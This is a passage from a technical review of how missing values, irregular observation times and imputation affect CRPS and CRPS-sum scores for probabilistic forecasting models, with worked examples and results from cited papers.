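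No fixed correction would undo the effect, because the effect depends on the correlations between the series. Li, Leung and Wu repeated the comparison on simulated movements of a hopping robot, with 14 variables, half of which are missing at a typical asynchronous time. CRPS-sum changed by between −18% and +8%, depending on the model, possibly because some of the robot's positions and velocities offset each other in the complete total, and removing variables also removes the cancellation.

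Scores within one asynchronous test remain comparable because every model faces the same gaps. But the total may mean little, since the paper's climate data combine precipitation, snowfall, snow depth, and maximum and minimum temperature. Depending on which are observed, the score may reflect mainly temperature at one time and mainly snow at another. The paper also describes the forecast distribution for CRPS-sum as a sum of the variables' estimated distribution functions. Doing that would not give the distribution of the total, which requires adding the variables' values within each sample, so anyone reproducing these scores should check the code.

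### Filling the gaps

Suppose ten independent Gaussian series each have mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The table shows the average CRPS-sum of a forecaster who knows the true distribution.

| Treatment | One series missing | Five series missing |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps, for comparison | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Add up the series on record | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| Enter zero for each gap | 82.5 | 482 |
| Enter the mean, 100, for each gap | 16.9 | 13.1 |

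With one gap filled by a zero, a perfect forecast of the total is centred on 1,000, but the recorded total is centred on 900. A forecaster who forecast every series 10% too low would score 16.9 at such a step and look five times better than a perfect forecaster.

Even if each value has only a 1% chance of being missing, recording missing values as zeros raises the perfect forecaster's average CRPS-sum by 37%, from 17.8 to 24.5. The marginal CRPS rises by 16%. As with other filled-in outcomes, a model that learned to predict the zeros would beat the perfect forecaster. It would average 23.8 by giving the right probabilities to totals near 900 and 800.

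Filling with the mean does much less harm, but it makes the recorded total less variable than the real one. With five of the ten series filled, a forecaster who understates the spread of the total by 29% scores 12.6, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 13.1. Both scores are well below the 17.8 for complete data, so the model appears to have improved when only the data have changed. If the series are correlated, a long-run mean can also be far from the missing value. On a cloudy day, for example, it fills in an average day's output for a plant whose data are missing.

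Zeros often enter the data by accident. Li, Leung and Wu store a zero for each missing value and use a separate mask to show which values are missing. This is harmless as long as the mask stays with the data. If the mask is lost, signs of such zeros include a midday zero at one plant while its neighbours are producing, a long run of zeros at the start of a series, and zeros in every series at the same moment.

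The code that adds up the series can also cause the error. In NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, an ordinary sum that includes a missing value returns a missing value, so that time step drops out of the score. The function `nansum` skips missing values. Using it on the outcomes while summing every series in the forecast samples has the same effect as replacing the missing outcomes with zeros.

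### What forecasting software does

Evaluation libraries handle gaps differently, and their general settings may not suit a total across series. AutoGluon's *Metrics* page describes fev, a library for testing forecasters, which computes each metric separately for every series and then averages the results. A gap in one series therefore can't affect another's score, but fev's standard procedure never adds the series together.

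WeatherBench-X, a library that scores weather forecasts, can ignore masked values if the user switches this option on. According to its *Handle NaNs* guide, the library accepts a mask on the outcomes or on the forecasts, but not on both. Masking individual scores this way works for the marginal CRPS. For CRPS-sum, the mask must be applied to the individual series, in both the forecast and the outcome, before the series are summed.

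A missing value in the model's inputs can also affect the score. GluonTS's *MeanEstimator should be able to ignore NANs in training* (2022), an issue report for that forecasting library, describes a test with a single missing value in one series' recent history. A constant predictor still got normal scores, but a predictor that repeats past values got undefined scores for the affected series and normal ones for the rest. In a joint forecast, one undefined series would make the forecast total undefined in every sample. Either that step is dropped too, or `nansum` produces a forecast total that leaves out a plant included in the observed total.

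The paper by Salinas and colleagues that introduced CRPS-sum gives no rule in its main text for computing the total when some series are missing, so later users have had to choose their own.

### Forecasts that agree about every subset

Evaluators who add up only the recorded series need a forecast for a different set of series at each step. They can get it in two ways. They can draw samples for all the series and delete the missing ones, or they can ask the model directly for the series on record. The results match only if the model is marginalisation consistent, which means that

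∫ p(y₁, …, y_K) dy_K = p(y₁, …, y_{K−1}),

where the left side uses the joint forecast for K values, and the right side is the model's forecast when the user asks for only the first K − 1. The same must hold for every other subset. Klötergens, Hanika and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Multivariate Time Series*, give the example of a weather model whose forecast for tomorrow's temperature should not change because someone also asked about snow.

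A model that accepts any list of series and times may be inconsistent, meaning that its joint forecast for 136 plants differs from the one obtained by forecasting 137 plants and deleting one. CRPS-sum then depends on which of the two forecasts the evaluator scored. A model that always outputs every series has only one joint distribution, so it doesn't have this problem.

When the user asks only for the recorded values, the request also reveals which values are missing, and an inconsistent model can exploit this. In the example of the two plants with the same weather, B's meter fails whenever B produces 2 MWh. A model could learn to forecast 2 MWh when asked about A alone and 0 for both plants when asked about both. It would get a perfect score with no skill at predicting the weather. A consistent model can't do this, because its forecast for A is the same whether or not the user asks about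 B.

GP-Copula is consistent when a user drops series. The covariance between two series depends only on those two, so dropping a series removes its row and column from the covariance matrix. Salinas and colleagues used this property to train the model on random groups of 20 series at a time. But the model assumes Gaussian dependence between series, and later work has tried to combine consistency with more flexible forms of dependence.

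### ProFITi, MOSES and Gaussian mixture copulas

Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues presented ProFITi in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregularly Sampled Time Series with Missing Values* (2024). The model forecasts a joint distribution for any list of series and times. It passes Gaussian noise through a chain of reversible steps, some of which mix the requested values so that they can depend on one another. They tested it on three sets of intensive-care records and one set of US climate data. In PhysioNet'12, one of the medical sets, the number of values to forecast ranges from 3 to 49.

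The ProFITi paper rejected CRPS-sum for its model comparison, citing Koochali and colleagues' finding that simple noise models can beat trained ones. It used the joint log score of the recorded values, divided by their number. This score works for any set of recorded values because it doesn't require a sum across series, but the model must provide a density. On this score, ProFITi beat the next best model by an average of 2.0 per value.

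ProFITi is not marginalisation consistent. Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Marginalization Consistent Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregular Time Series*, measured the effect by having it predict one value at a time. They also proposed a consistent alternative, MOSES, a weighted mixture of several parts. Each part draws correlated Gaussian values and reshapes each value separately. The weights depend on the past data but not on which values the user requests. Dropping a value therefore only deletes its row and column from each part's covariance matrix.

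Klötergens and colleagues get consistency in a similar way but forecast the marginals and the dependence with separate networks. MargFlow forecasts each value alone, and GMCP then joins these forecasts with a copula from a mixture of Gaussians, which allows dependence with several clusters. The table gives log scores per value (lower is better).

| Model | Consistent | Score for | US climate | PhysioNet'12 | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
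|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFITi | no | joint forecast | −3.23 | −0.65 | −0.38 | −1.78 |
| MOSES | yes | joint forecast | −3.36 | −0.49 | −0.31 | −1.67 |
| MargFlow with GMCP | yes | joint forecast | −4.14 | −0.75 | −0.84 | −2.20 |
| ProFITi | no | single values | −3.32 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| MOSES | yes | single values | −3.36 | −0.27 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| MargFlow | yes | single values | −3.95 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.83 |

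On the three medical data sets, ProFITi has slightly better joint scores than MOSES but much worse scores for single values. The single-value gap of 1.13 on MIMIC-IV means that MOSES typically gave the actual value about three times the density that ProFITi did. The weakness comes from moving between query sizes, since a version of ProFITi trained only on single values scored −0.78 there. But a user who used separate versions for joint forecasts and single values could get forecasts that disagree.

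MOSES gives up some flexibility to be consistent. For example, it can't give more weight to one part for short-term requests and to another for long-term ones. Some of ProFITi's lead on joint forecasts comes from the network it uses to process past data. When both models used the same network, MOSES had the better joint score on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV but the worse one on PhysioNet'12.

GMCP's results show that a consistent model need not forecast worse overall. They also show how much a joint log score depends on the marginals. MargFlow alone, treating every value as independent, scores better than ProFITi's joint forecasts on three of the four data sets. Adding the copula improves the score by 0.17 to 0.38 per value, and only this improvement comes from modeling dependence.

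Klötergens and colleagues also checked whether adding a copula leaves the marginals unchanged, as it should by definition. They compared samples from MargFlow with samples from MargFlow plus a copula, using the difference between two sets of MargFlow samples as a baseline. With TACTiS-2, an earlier and very flexible copula model that they adapted to these data, the marginals differed by 5 to 40 times the baseline. With GMCP, they differed by about the baseline or slightly more. TACTiS-2 still came close to GMCP on joint scores, and did better on the climate data, so a good joint score doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts.

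The simplest safeguard when comparing models by CRPS-sum is to request forecasts of the same full set of series from every model at every step and drop the missing series before summing. The request then contains no information about which values were recorded, and each model's partial totals all come from a single joint forecast.

### What to report

A paper that gives CRPS-sum on incomplete data should state:

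- the share of values missing, the share of time steps with every series on record, and any known cause of the gaps;
- whether the evaluators dropped incomplete steps, added up the recorded series or filled the gaps, and with what;
- how the data file marks a missing value, and whether the mask acts on the forecast samples, the outcomes and the divisor alike;
- how many series the scored totals contain, with separate scores for complete and incomplete steps if both are common;
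- whether the evaluators drew the full joint forecast and deleted series, or asked each model only for the values on record;
- the marginal CRPS on the same recorded values;
- whether the ranking changes under another treatment of the gaps, such as group totals in place of the full total.

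## How does irregular timing of observations change a score?

The usual average of the CRPS gives every reading the same weight, so when readings arrive at uneven times, periods with many readings count more than periods with few. The average then measures how well a model forecasts at the times of the readings, which may differ from how well it forecasts over the whole period. Giving less weight to readings that lie close together can correct this. The main test of this correction covers squared and absolute errors, but not the CRPS of a full distribution.

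### Data without a fixed clock

The solar records have an hourly grid with some empty cells. Other records have no grid, and *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2026) writes them as a list of triplets, each giving a time, a series and a value. A nurse may measure a patient's blood sugar at 9:10 and 9:40 and not again until evening. A software project's log gets many entries while developers are working on it and few or none when they stop.

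The timing of observations often depends on the values being measured. Doctors schedule more check-ups for patients in critical condition and after a treatment (Vanderschueren, Curth and colleagues, 2023, *Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time*). Abnormal values therefore make up a larger share of hospital records than of patients' actual values over time.

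Researchers use the CRPS to score forecasts of irregularly timed data, such as the intensive-care blood-sugar readings in *Continuous time recurrent neural networks* (2023). They usually take a plain average of the scores over all the values to forecast, as in *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026). Pooling all patients this way makes one with 60 readings count ten times as much as one with 6. Averaging within each patient first removes that imbalance, but a patient's hours with many readings still count more than those with few.

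### A busy spell and a quiet one

Two models forecast a patient's blood sugar for the next 24 hours. The patient is unstable for the first 4 hours, when nurses take 16 readings, and stable for the other 20 hours, when they take 4 readings.

| Average CRPS (mg/dL) | Unstable hours | Calm hours | Over the 20 readings | Over the 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 6 | **9.2** | 6.7 |
| Model B | 14 | 4 | 12.0 | **5.7** |

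The unstable spell lasts a sixth of the day but contains four fifths of the readings. Model A therefore has the better score when averaged over readings, but model B does when averaged over time.

### Observed-time and continuous-time risk

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, define the two quantities for any score ℓ(t) that measures a model's error on one series at time t. Let p(t) be the density of that series' reading times and T the length of the forecast period. Then

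observed-time risk = average over series of ∫ ℓ(t) p(t) dt,

continuous-time risk = average over series of (1/T) ∫ ℓ(t) dt.

The ordinary average estimates the first. In the example, p(t) is 0.2 per hour during the unstable spell and 0.01 afterwards.

To find out where the difference comes from, Li and colleagues add a third quantity between the two, the global-time risk. It replaces each series' own density with the average density over all series. The gap between observed-time and continuous-time risk then splits into two parts:

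- **Series-specific timing** (observed-time minus global-time risk): the covariance, across series, between a series' error at time t and its own density of readings there, integrated over time.
- **Overall timing** (global-time minus continuous-time risk): the covariance, over time, between the average error and the average density multiplied by T.

Suppose each patient on a ward has one bad half-day, when a model scores 10, and one good half-day, when it scores 2, and nurses take 80% of each patient's readings in the bad half. The observed-time risk is 8.4 and the continuous-time risk is 6. If everyone's bad half is the morning, the whole 2.4 gap comes from overall timing. If half the patients are worse in the morning and half in the evening, the whole gap comes from series-specific timing. The ward's readings then cover the day evenly, so the problem would not be visible in a plot of all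 the reading times together.

### Weighting by the density of readings

The correction divides each error by the estimated density at its time:

corrected score for one series = Σᵢ [ℓ(tᵢ) / p̂(tᵢ)] / Σᵢ [1 / p̂(tᵢ)]

The evaluator then averages these scores over the series. In the blood-sugar example, readings from the unstable spell get a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 100, which gives averages over the day of 6.7 for A and 5.7 for B. These averages are less precise, since the 20 weighted readings are only about as informative as 6 equally weighted ones.

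This is inverse-probability weighting applied to observation times. Medical statisticians weight patient visits similarly, and *Off-Policy Evaluation with Irregularly-Spaced, Outcome-Dependent Observation Times* (2024) uses the same idea to estimate cumulative reward from irregular observations.

The density is usually unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate it from the reading times. For a given reading, they center a bell-shaped curve on the time of each other reading in the series and add up the curves' heights at the given reading's time. They prove that the corrected score converges to the continuous-time risk as the number of series and the number of readings in each grow, so in the limit its error is no larger than the ordinary average's.

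### How well the correction worked

Checking the correction requires data with a known value at every moment. Li and colleagues made two synthetic data sets and removed readings from two regularly sampled ones, on weather and on electricity transformers. On each data set, they trained five models and scored them on 128 test series with 128 future readings each. A setting between 0 and 0.99 controlled how many of the readings fell in a cluster early in the forecast period.

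With evenly spread readings, both scores matched the true risk. At a setting of 0.9, on a synthetic data set that starts smooth and later oscillates strongly, the ordinary squared error missed the true risk by 80.6% on average and the corrected one by 34.7%. These are the scores, in hundredths:

| Model | Ordinary squared error | Corrected squared error | True continuous-time risk |
|---|---|---|---|
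| SeFT | 1.09 | 8.70 | 6.26 |
| CRU | 0.65 | 8.81 | 6.48 |
| KAFNet | 1.54 | 9.04 | 6.75 |
| tPatchGNN | 0.91 | 9.38 | 6.91 |
| GraFITi | 2.57 | 9.88 | 7.66 |

(The paper's main text calls the second model GRU-D and the appendix calls it CRU.)

The ordinary error is far too low because most readings fall in the easy, smooth stretch. The corrected error puts the models in the right order, as it did on all four data sets at this setting, but it is 29% to 39% too high, probably because of the density estimate. In this test the published formula makes each bump in the estimate about 1.6% of the forecast period wide, while readings outside the cluster lie about 8% apart on average. An isolated reading then looks thousands of times rarer than it is and gets almost all the weight, so the score mainly reflects the sparse, difficult stretch. On the weather data, where errors differ less over time,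 the ordinary error was off by 15% and the corrected one by 3%.

The second test covered eleven models on eight real data sets, including hospital records, climate stations, stock prices and network traffic. Replacing the ordinary squared error with the corrected one changed the ranking on five of the eight data sets and the best model on two. Of the 440 pairs of models, 11 swapped places, and the ordinary errors in each of those pairs were within about 1.5% of each other. On the hospital data, HyperIMTS overtook GraFITi, which had led by 0.8%, but GraFITi's error varied between training runs by about five times that gap. So the correction mostly reordered models that the test could barely separate. The true risk is unknown on real data, so these results can't show which ranking was right.

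### From squared error to the CRPS

The derivation applies to any score that an evaluator can compute from the forecast and the outcome at a single time, so it covers the CRPS of one series as well as squared error. The convergence proof also requires the score to have an upper limit, which the CRPS has if outcomes and forecasts stay within a fixed range.

Some of this evidence applies directly to CRPS, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error and Li and colleagues repeated their real-data comparison with absolute errors. The effect was smaller than with squared errors. On the US climate records, the correction raised the squared error by about 10% and the absolute error by about 3%. HyperIMTS again overtook GraFITi on the hospital data.

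They did not test forecasts that are full distributions. Timing could matter more for those, because a good forecast is wider when its information is older. Some evaluations, including that of Li, Leung and Wu, forecast each reading from the ones before it. If nurses take readings at 6, 7, 8 and 9 a.m. every day, three of the four forecasts are for only one hour ahead, although the last reading is much older than that for most of the day. If the quantity drifts like a random walk and the CRPS is 1 for a forecast one hour ahead, the CRPS averages 1.9 over the readings and 2.8 over the whole day. Weighting the readings cannot fully correct this, because none of them fall in the middle of the gap.

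In a time-weighted CRPS, any divisor should use the same weights and mask as the scores, and each series' weights should be based on the density of its own observation times. Li and colleagues instead use one weight per time for all variables. If nurses record a patient's heart rate every hour but test the patient's blood only at hours 1, 2, 3 and 20, the combined observation times are evenly spaced, so all four blood tests get about the same weight even though the first three are close together.

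### Totals of series that never coincide

Irregular timing causes a further problem for CRPS-sum, which needs values from several series at the same instant. If ten series have independent random reading times, no two readings coincide exactly, so each sum contains only one series and CRPS-sum equals the marginal CRPS.

Rounding observation times to a grid creates overlaps. Li and colleagues, for example, put their 96 hospital variables into half-hour slots. The table shows the effect on ten series that each have a reading every four hours on average.

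| Width of time slot | Series in an average non-empty slot | Slots with all ten series |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1.6 | almost none |
| 1 hour | 2.4 | almost none |
| 4 hours | 6.3 | 1% |
| 12 hours | 9.5 | 60% |

The evaluator's choice of time slot determines how much CRPS-sum tests dependence between series. With 12-hour slots, CRPS-sum adds one series' morning value to another's evening value. Time weights don't help, since they change how much each total counts but not which series it contains.

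The GMCP comparison instead uses the energy score for joint forecasts. That score can be computed for any set of values at any times, but it grows with the number of values. For independent values of equal spread, a perfect forecast of 48 readings scores about four times as high as a perfect forecast of 3, so patients with many readings again dominate an unweighted average.

### When to leave the score alone

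Nurses take more readings when a patient is unstable because those hours matter more. A doctor adjusting insulin needs good forecasts in those hours and would be right to prefer model A in the blood-sugar example. The ordinary average roughly measures how useful a forecast is to this doctor, and the correction would remove the extra weight on unstable hours that the doctor wants.

That argument fails when the timing of observations is unrelated to their importance. In the CESNET network traffic data, one of the eight data sets, most of the irregularity comes from scheduling delays and logging jitter, so there is no reason to care more about the minutes that happened to be logged.

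Continuous-time risk makes no sense for some data. The GDELT data, for example, record features of news events, such as their average tone, and there is no tone to forecast between events.

An evaluator can also choose which times count more. If q(t) describes when people will use the forecast, weighting each score by q(t)/p̂(t) gives the average score over those times. A hospital could count the hours of insulin treatment double, regardless of the nurses' schedule. Publishing both the ordinary and the reweighted score shows whether the choice affects the ranking.

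### Where the weights go wrong

The convergence proof assumes that readings can occur at any time in the forecast period. Stock prices don't meet this condition because there are no trades while the market is closed, and weighting cannot make up for a weekend without data.

The correction also assumes many readings per series, each at an independent time. With two readings it has no effect, because each one's density depends only on its distance from the other, so their weights are equal. With readings at hours 1, 2 and 20 of a day, the published formula gives the last one more than 90% of the weight, although it is the nearest reading for only 13 of the 24 hours. Weighting each reading by the number of hours nearest to it would be steadier here, with weights of 1.5, 9.5 and 13.

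Timing that depends on the value itself is harder to handle. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is high or normal with equal probability each hour, independently of the hour before. The nurse records every high value but only one normal value in four. Then 80% of the recorded values are high, and a forecast of an 80% chance of a high value scores better than the correct 50%, as with other gaps that depend on the outcome. Density weights don't fix this, because the readings are spread evenly over the day and each normal reading would have to count four times. In theory, the density in the formula depends on the whole path of values and would supply those weights, but a density estimated from reading times alone cannot. Such an estimate works better when high spells last long enough to contain a visible cluster of readings.

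Medical statisticians deal with this by modelling the visit rate from what they know about the patient. *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (2018) warns that leaving out any variable related to the visits biases the result. Vanderschueren and colleagues extend Rubin's three classes of missing data to continuous time. In one class, "sampling at random", the recorded history explains the timing of visits. If patients come in because of unrecorded symptoms, the history does not explain the timing, and the right weights cannot be found from the data alone.

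One can still test how much the unknown part of the timing matters. *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) multiplies the visit rate by a factor proportional to exp(−αY), where Y is the current outcome and α is a number the analyst chooses. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary weights, and a negative α means that high values were more likely to be recorded. If a ranking of forecasters stays the same for every plausible α, the unknown part of the timing probably doesn't explain it.

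### Missing rate and irregular timing are different problems

*BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eleven irregular data sets, measures missing rate and sampling irregularity separately. The missing rate is the share of empty cells among all variables at the recorded times. Sampling irregularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between readings divided by the average gap, so it is 0 for an even schedule. Five of the data sets also appear in *Beyond MSE*, though the two teams prepared them differently. The last column gives the average change in the eleven models' squared errors after the correction.

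| Data set | Missing rate | Sampling irregularity | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT (news events) | 4% | 1.28 | −6% |
| USHCN (US climate) | 78% | 1.00 | +10% |
| CESNET (network traffic) | 0% | 0.64 | −3% |
| FNSPID (stock prices) | 0.1% | 0.61 | −0.5% |
| Human Activity (body sensors) | 75% | 0.40 | −0.5% |

The correction made the most difference on the two data sets with the most irregular timing, regardless of their missing rate. However, there were only five data sets, and irregular gaps alone do not bias an average. For example, readings that arrive completely at random at a constant rate have an irregularity of about 1, but they cover the period evenly, so weighting them only adds noise.

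Missing values seem to be a greater obstacle than irregular timing for the forecasting models themselves. Yan and colleagues ran three foundation models without further training. One of them, MIRA, came within 4% of the best specialised model's squared error on records of a computer cluster, which have the most irregular timing in the benchmark (4.11) but only 6% of values missing. On PhysioNet, hospital records with 86% of values missing, its error was 19 times the best model's, although its developers built it for medical data. This contrast comes mainly from MIRA, since the other two models did badly on both datasets.

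No model was best on every dataset. tPatchGNN had the lowest squared error on PhysioNet, but on the US climate data its error was among the highest of the specialised models, and DUET, a model designed for regular series, had the lowest. Yan and colleagues also ranked the models by dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves while allowing shifts in time, and got a different order. Their metrics do not include the CRPS, so the benchmark tests only point forecasts. Its squared error gives every recorded value the same weight.

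## How is the CRPS used to score filled-in missing values?

Probabilistic imputation replaces each missing value with a distribution over the values it could have had, usually as a set of samples. To score it, researchers hide some recorded values, have the method fill them in, and compute the CRPS of the samples against the hidden values. This tests the method only on recorded values, so it can rank methods in the wrong order if the values that are really missing are different. Statisticians have proposed scores and weights that correct for the difference, but these work only if the recorded data explain why values are missing.

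Unlike the outcome of a forecast, a missing value is usually never observed, so the CRPS is computed on known values that were deliberately hidden from the model.

### The hide-and-score test

Tashiro and colleagues' CSDI paper, whose forecasting results appeared earlier, was mainly about imputation. CSDI is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible values step by step, guided here by the recorded values. The researchers train the network the same way they test it, by hiding some recorded values and having it restore them.

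Tashiro and colleagues used two data sets. The first holds 48 hours of hourly records for 4,000 intensive-care patients, with 35 variables and about 80% of the cells empty. In this set, they hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the recorded test values at random. The second holds fine-particle readings from 36 stations in Beijing, with about 13% missing. Its artificial gaps copy the pattern of the real gaps in the following month.

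As in their forecasting tests, they drew 100 samples for each value, approximated the CRPS at 19 quantile levels, and divided the total CRPS by the sum of the absolute values, including only the hidden values in both sums.

| Method | Hospital, 10% hidden | Hospital, 50% hidden | Hospital, 90% hidden | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-VAE | 0.574 | 0.774 | 0.998 | 0.397 |
| V-RIN | 0.808 | 0.831 | 0.922 | 0.526 |
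| Multitask Gaussian process | 0.489 | 0.581 | 0.942 | 0.301 |
| Diffusion model not trained to fill gaps | 0.360 | 0.458 | 0.671 | 0.135 |
| CSDI | **0.238** | **0.330** | **0.522** | **0.108** |

CSDI's scores were 43% to 64% below those of the best older method in each setting. That method was V-RIN, a recurrent neural network, when 90% of the values were hidden, and the Gaussian process in the other three settings. Five or ten samples were enough to beat the older methods, and using more than 50 brought little further gain.

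Tashiro and colleagues standardised each hospital variable to an average of zero. Always answering zero therefore scores 1.0, as with the simulated financial returns earlier, and drawing from a variable's overall distribution scores about 0.71 if the values are Gaussian. So GP-VAE, a neural network combined with a Gaussian process, did no better than filling in averages when 90% of the recorded values were hidden. That setting is also far from the real task, because it leaves the method about 2% of all cells to work from, instead of the 20% it would have in practice.

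### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Valdes Jara, Chapman and Meyers (2026), in *RDDMPI*, still used this protocol, with the same 100 samples, 19 levels and divisor. Their method uses diffusion to model the error of a single estimate from another network. They tested it on five data sets, with scattered gaps and with a mixture of scattered gaps and long runs, and it had the lowest CRPS in eight of the ten settings. On exchange rates with scattered gaps it scored 0.018 against CSDI's 0.099. On weather data the two were almost level (0.0420 against 0.0421), and CSDI was slightly better when the gaps included long runs.

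Scores from different papers are hard to combine. *ProCTI* (2026) reports a CRPS of 0.222 for CSDI on PhysioNet hospital data with 50% missing, a third lower than the 0.330 in CSDI's own paper. That difference is far larger than the gap between ProCTI's new method (0.159) and the next-best method (0.165).

The formula also varies between papers. *CFMI* (2025) reports both the ordinary CRPS and CSDI's normalised version, and notes that they behave slightly differently. *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (2026) computes the plug-in estimate from pairs of samples and averages it without a divisor. Standard normal values have a mean absolute value of 0.80, so CSDI's divisor alone would raise the same score by 25%.

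Newer benchmarks focus more on the shape of the gaps. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for data from wearable devices, simulates both general recording failures and gaps tied to particular activities or sensor limits. *From Reconstruction to Imputation* (2026) hides one entire variable at a time, whereas researchers usually train and test a method on the same kind of partial gap.

The shape of the gaps can matter when someone uses such a test to choose a method. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, picked the best of three classifiers on 64 data sets after deleting either scattered points or one long block from each series. When the gaps in the validation data had a different shape from those in the test data, the choice changed in 35.5% of comparisons. Accuracy fell by 1.14 percentage points on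 average, and by 2.46 points with 30% of values missing. The study concerns classification, not imputation, and the gaps never depended on the data values.

### When the hidden values differ from the missing ones

A mask can hide only recorded values, however realistic its shape. Suppose the pollution level at a monitor is either 10 or 50 micrograms per cubic metre, equally often. The monitor loses 10% of the low readings and 70% of the high ones, because heavy pollution clogs it. Over 1,000 hours, it records 450 low readings and 150 high ones, and misses 50 low and 350 high.

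| Distribution filled in for each gap | CRPS on hidden recorded values | CRPS on the real gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 75% low, 25% high | **7.5** | 20.0 |
| 50% low, 50% high | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 12.5% low, 87.5% high | 23.1 | **4.4** |

The first method fills gaps using the distribution of the recorded readings. It scores best when some recorded readings are hidden and used as the test, but it is the worst of the three on the real gaps. The third method gives the true distribution of the missing readings, yet it scores worst in the test. Hiding more readings would not help, since three quarters of the hidden readings would still be low. Readings from a second monitor that kept working would reveal the error, but most data sets have no such backup.

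The hospital data may have the opposite bias, since abnormal readings tend to be over-represented in such records.

### What a proper imputation score is

Can an evaluator rank imputation methods from the incomplete data alone? Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025), in *How to rank imputation methods?*, build on a definition that Näf and others published in 2023. Let P be the distribution of the incomplete data, P* the true distribution of the complete data, and H the distribution that an imputation method produces, which must leave recorded values unchanged. With lower scores better, an imputation score S is proper if

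S(P*, P) ≤ S(H, P) for every such H,

and strictly proper if only P* reaches the lowest score. S depends on P, so an evaluator can estimate it without the missing values.

No useful score can reliably rank the best method of filling in missing values first without an assumption about the gaps. A monitor's record of 450 low readings, 150 high ones and 400 gaps would look the same whether or not all the missing readings were low. A score computed from that record ranks the methods identically in both cases, although the best method differs.

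### Why "missing at random" is not enough

The hide-and-score test can fail even when values are missing at random, meaning that recorded data explain the gaps. Näf and colleagues give a counterexample with three independent quantities, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One third of the rows lack X₁, purely by chance. X₂ is missing with probability (2 − X₁)/3, so more often when X₁ is small. The remaining rows are complete. The data are missing at random because X₁ is recorded whenever X₂ is missing.

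The correct way to fill in X₁ is to draw it uniformly between 0 and 1. But the complete rows contain too many large values of X₁, with density 2x instead of 1. If an evaluator hides X₁ in those rows, the correct method has an average CRPS of 0.167, which is worse than the 0.133 of a method that draws from the density 2x. On the values that are actually missing, the correct method still scores 0.167, and the other method scores 0.200.

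Adding the rows that lack X₂ restores an even spread of X₁. However, the method must then fill in both values in those rows, where the gap in X₂ indicates that X₁ is probably small. A method that uses this information will again score better than the correct one. Hiding X₁ removes the value that explained the gaps in X₂, so the remaining data are no longer missing at random.

### The energy-I-Score

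Näf and colleagues avoid the clue by removing some columns. For each variable with gaps, their energy-I-Score works as follows:

1. Keep only the companion variables that are always on record when this variable is. For X₁, that leaves X₃.
2. Take the method's own values for the real gaps, and hide all the recorded values of the variable.
3. Have the method fill in each hidden value 50 times, learning only from the values it put in the real gaps.
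4. Compute the CRPS of the 50 draws against each hidden value, and average.

The recorded values now serve as a check on the values the method filled in. If the filled-in values follow the wrong distribution, the draws learned from them will not match the recorded values. The name comes from the energy score, which is the CRPS for a single variable. The paper reverses the sign in its formulas, so higher is better.

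The score is proper if the data are missing at random and, given the companion variables, each scored variable has the same distribution whether it is recorded or missing. The companions must also cover the same range of values in rows with and without gaps. These conditions hold when the gaps depend only on variables that are never missing. They fail for the pollution monitor if no other variable is recorded, and the method that copies the distribution of the recorded values would then score best here too.

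Even when the conditions hold, the score isn't strictly proper. It evaluates one variable at a time, so, like the marginal CRPS, it can miss errors in the dependence between variables. In a simulation where two variables had a correlation of 0.7 and were never missing together, it could not distinguish a correct method from one that filled in each variable independently of the other.

### How well it ranked methods

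In simulations, Näf and colleagues compared the energy-I-Score's ranking of imputation methods with a ranking based on the complete data. In a six-variable version of the counterexample, the energy-I-Score put the correct even draw first. An older imputation score, which uses a classifier to compare imputed rows with complete ones, ranked the lopsided draw above it. In a second simulation, the companion variables had very different averages in rows with different gaps. The energy-I-Score again put the same method first as the complete-data ranking, and the classifier-based score did not. In a third, with strongly nonlinear relationships, the energy-I-Score and complete-data rankings differed on the two best methods. None of the methods did well there, and a proper score is not guaranteed to put incorrect methods in any particular order.

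They also deleted 6.7% of the values from a survey of 9,915 American households and compared six methods. Lower scores are better here.

| Method | Energy-I-Score |
|---|---|
| Random forest with random draws | **1,372** |
| Decision trees with random draws | 1,543 |
| Random draws from the recorded values | 1,604 |
| GAIN, a neural network | 1,760 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1,800 |
| missForest | 1,883 |

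missForest, a popular method, finished behind random draws that ignore every other variable. It fills each gap with a single best guess, so its 50 draws hardly differ and its CRPS is close to an absolute error. Most benchmarks rank methods by squared or absolute error, which favours such guesses even though they make the completed data less variable than the real data.

The researchers then used the completed surveys to estimate how eligibility for a retirement savings plan affects household wealth. Under three of four estimation methods, the score's ranking of the imputation methods matched their ranking by how close their estimates came to those from the full data. For the standard errors, the imputation method that the score ranked second was arguably the best.

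These tests used tables of independent rows. The paper does not test time series, where neighbouring hours also carry information about a missing value.

### Weighting hidden values towards the real gaps

When recorded data explain the gaps, another remedy is to keep the hide-and-score test but give the hidden values different weights. Suppose a traffic counter next to the pollution monitor always works, and half of all hours are busy. The monitor now loses 70% of busy hours and 10% of quiet ones, at random within each group. Of 1,000 hours, it records 150 busy ones and 450 quiet ones.

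| Average CRPS | Quiet hours | Busy hours | Hidden values, unweighted | Hidden values, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2 | 8 | **3.5** | 7.3 |
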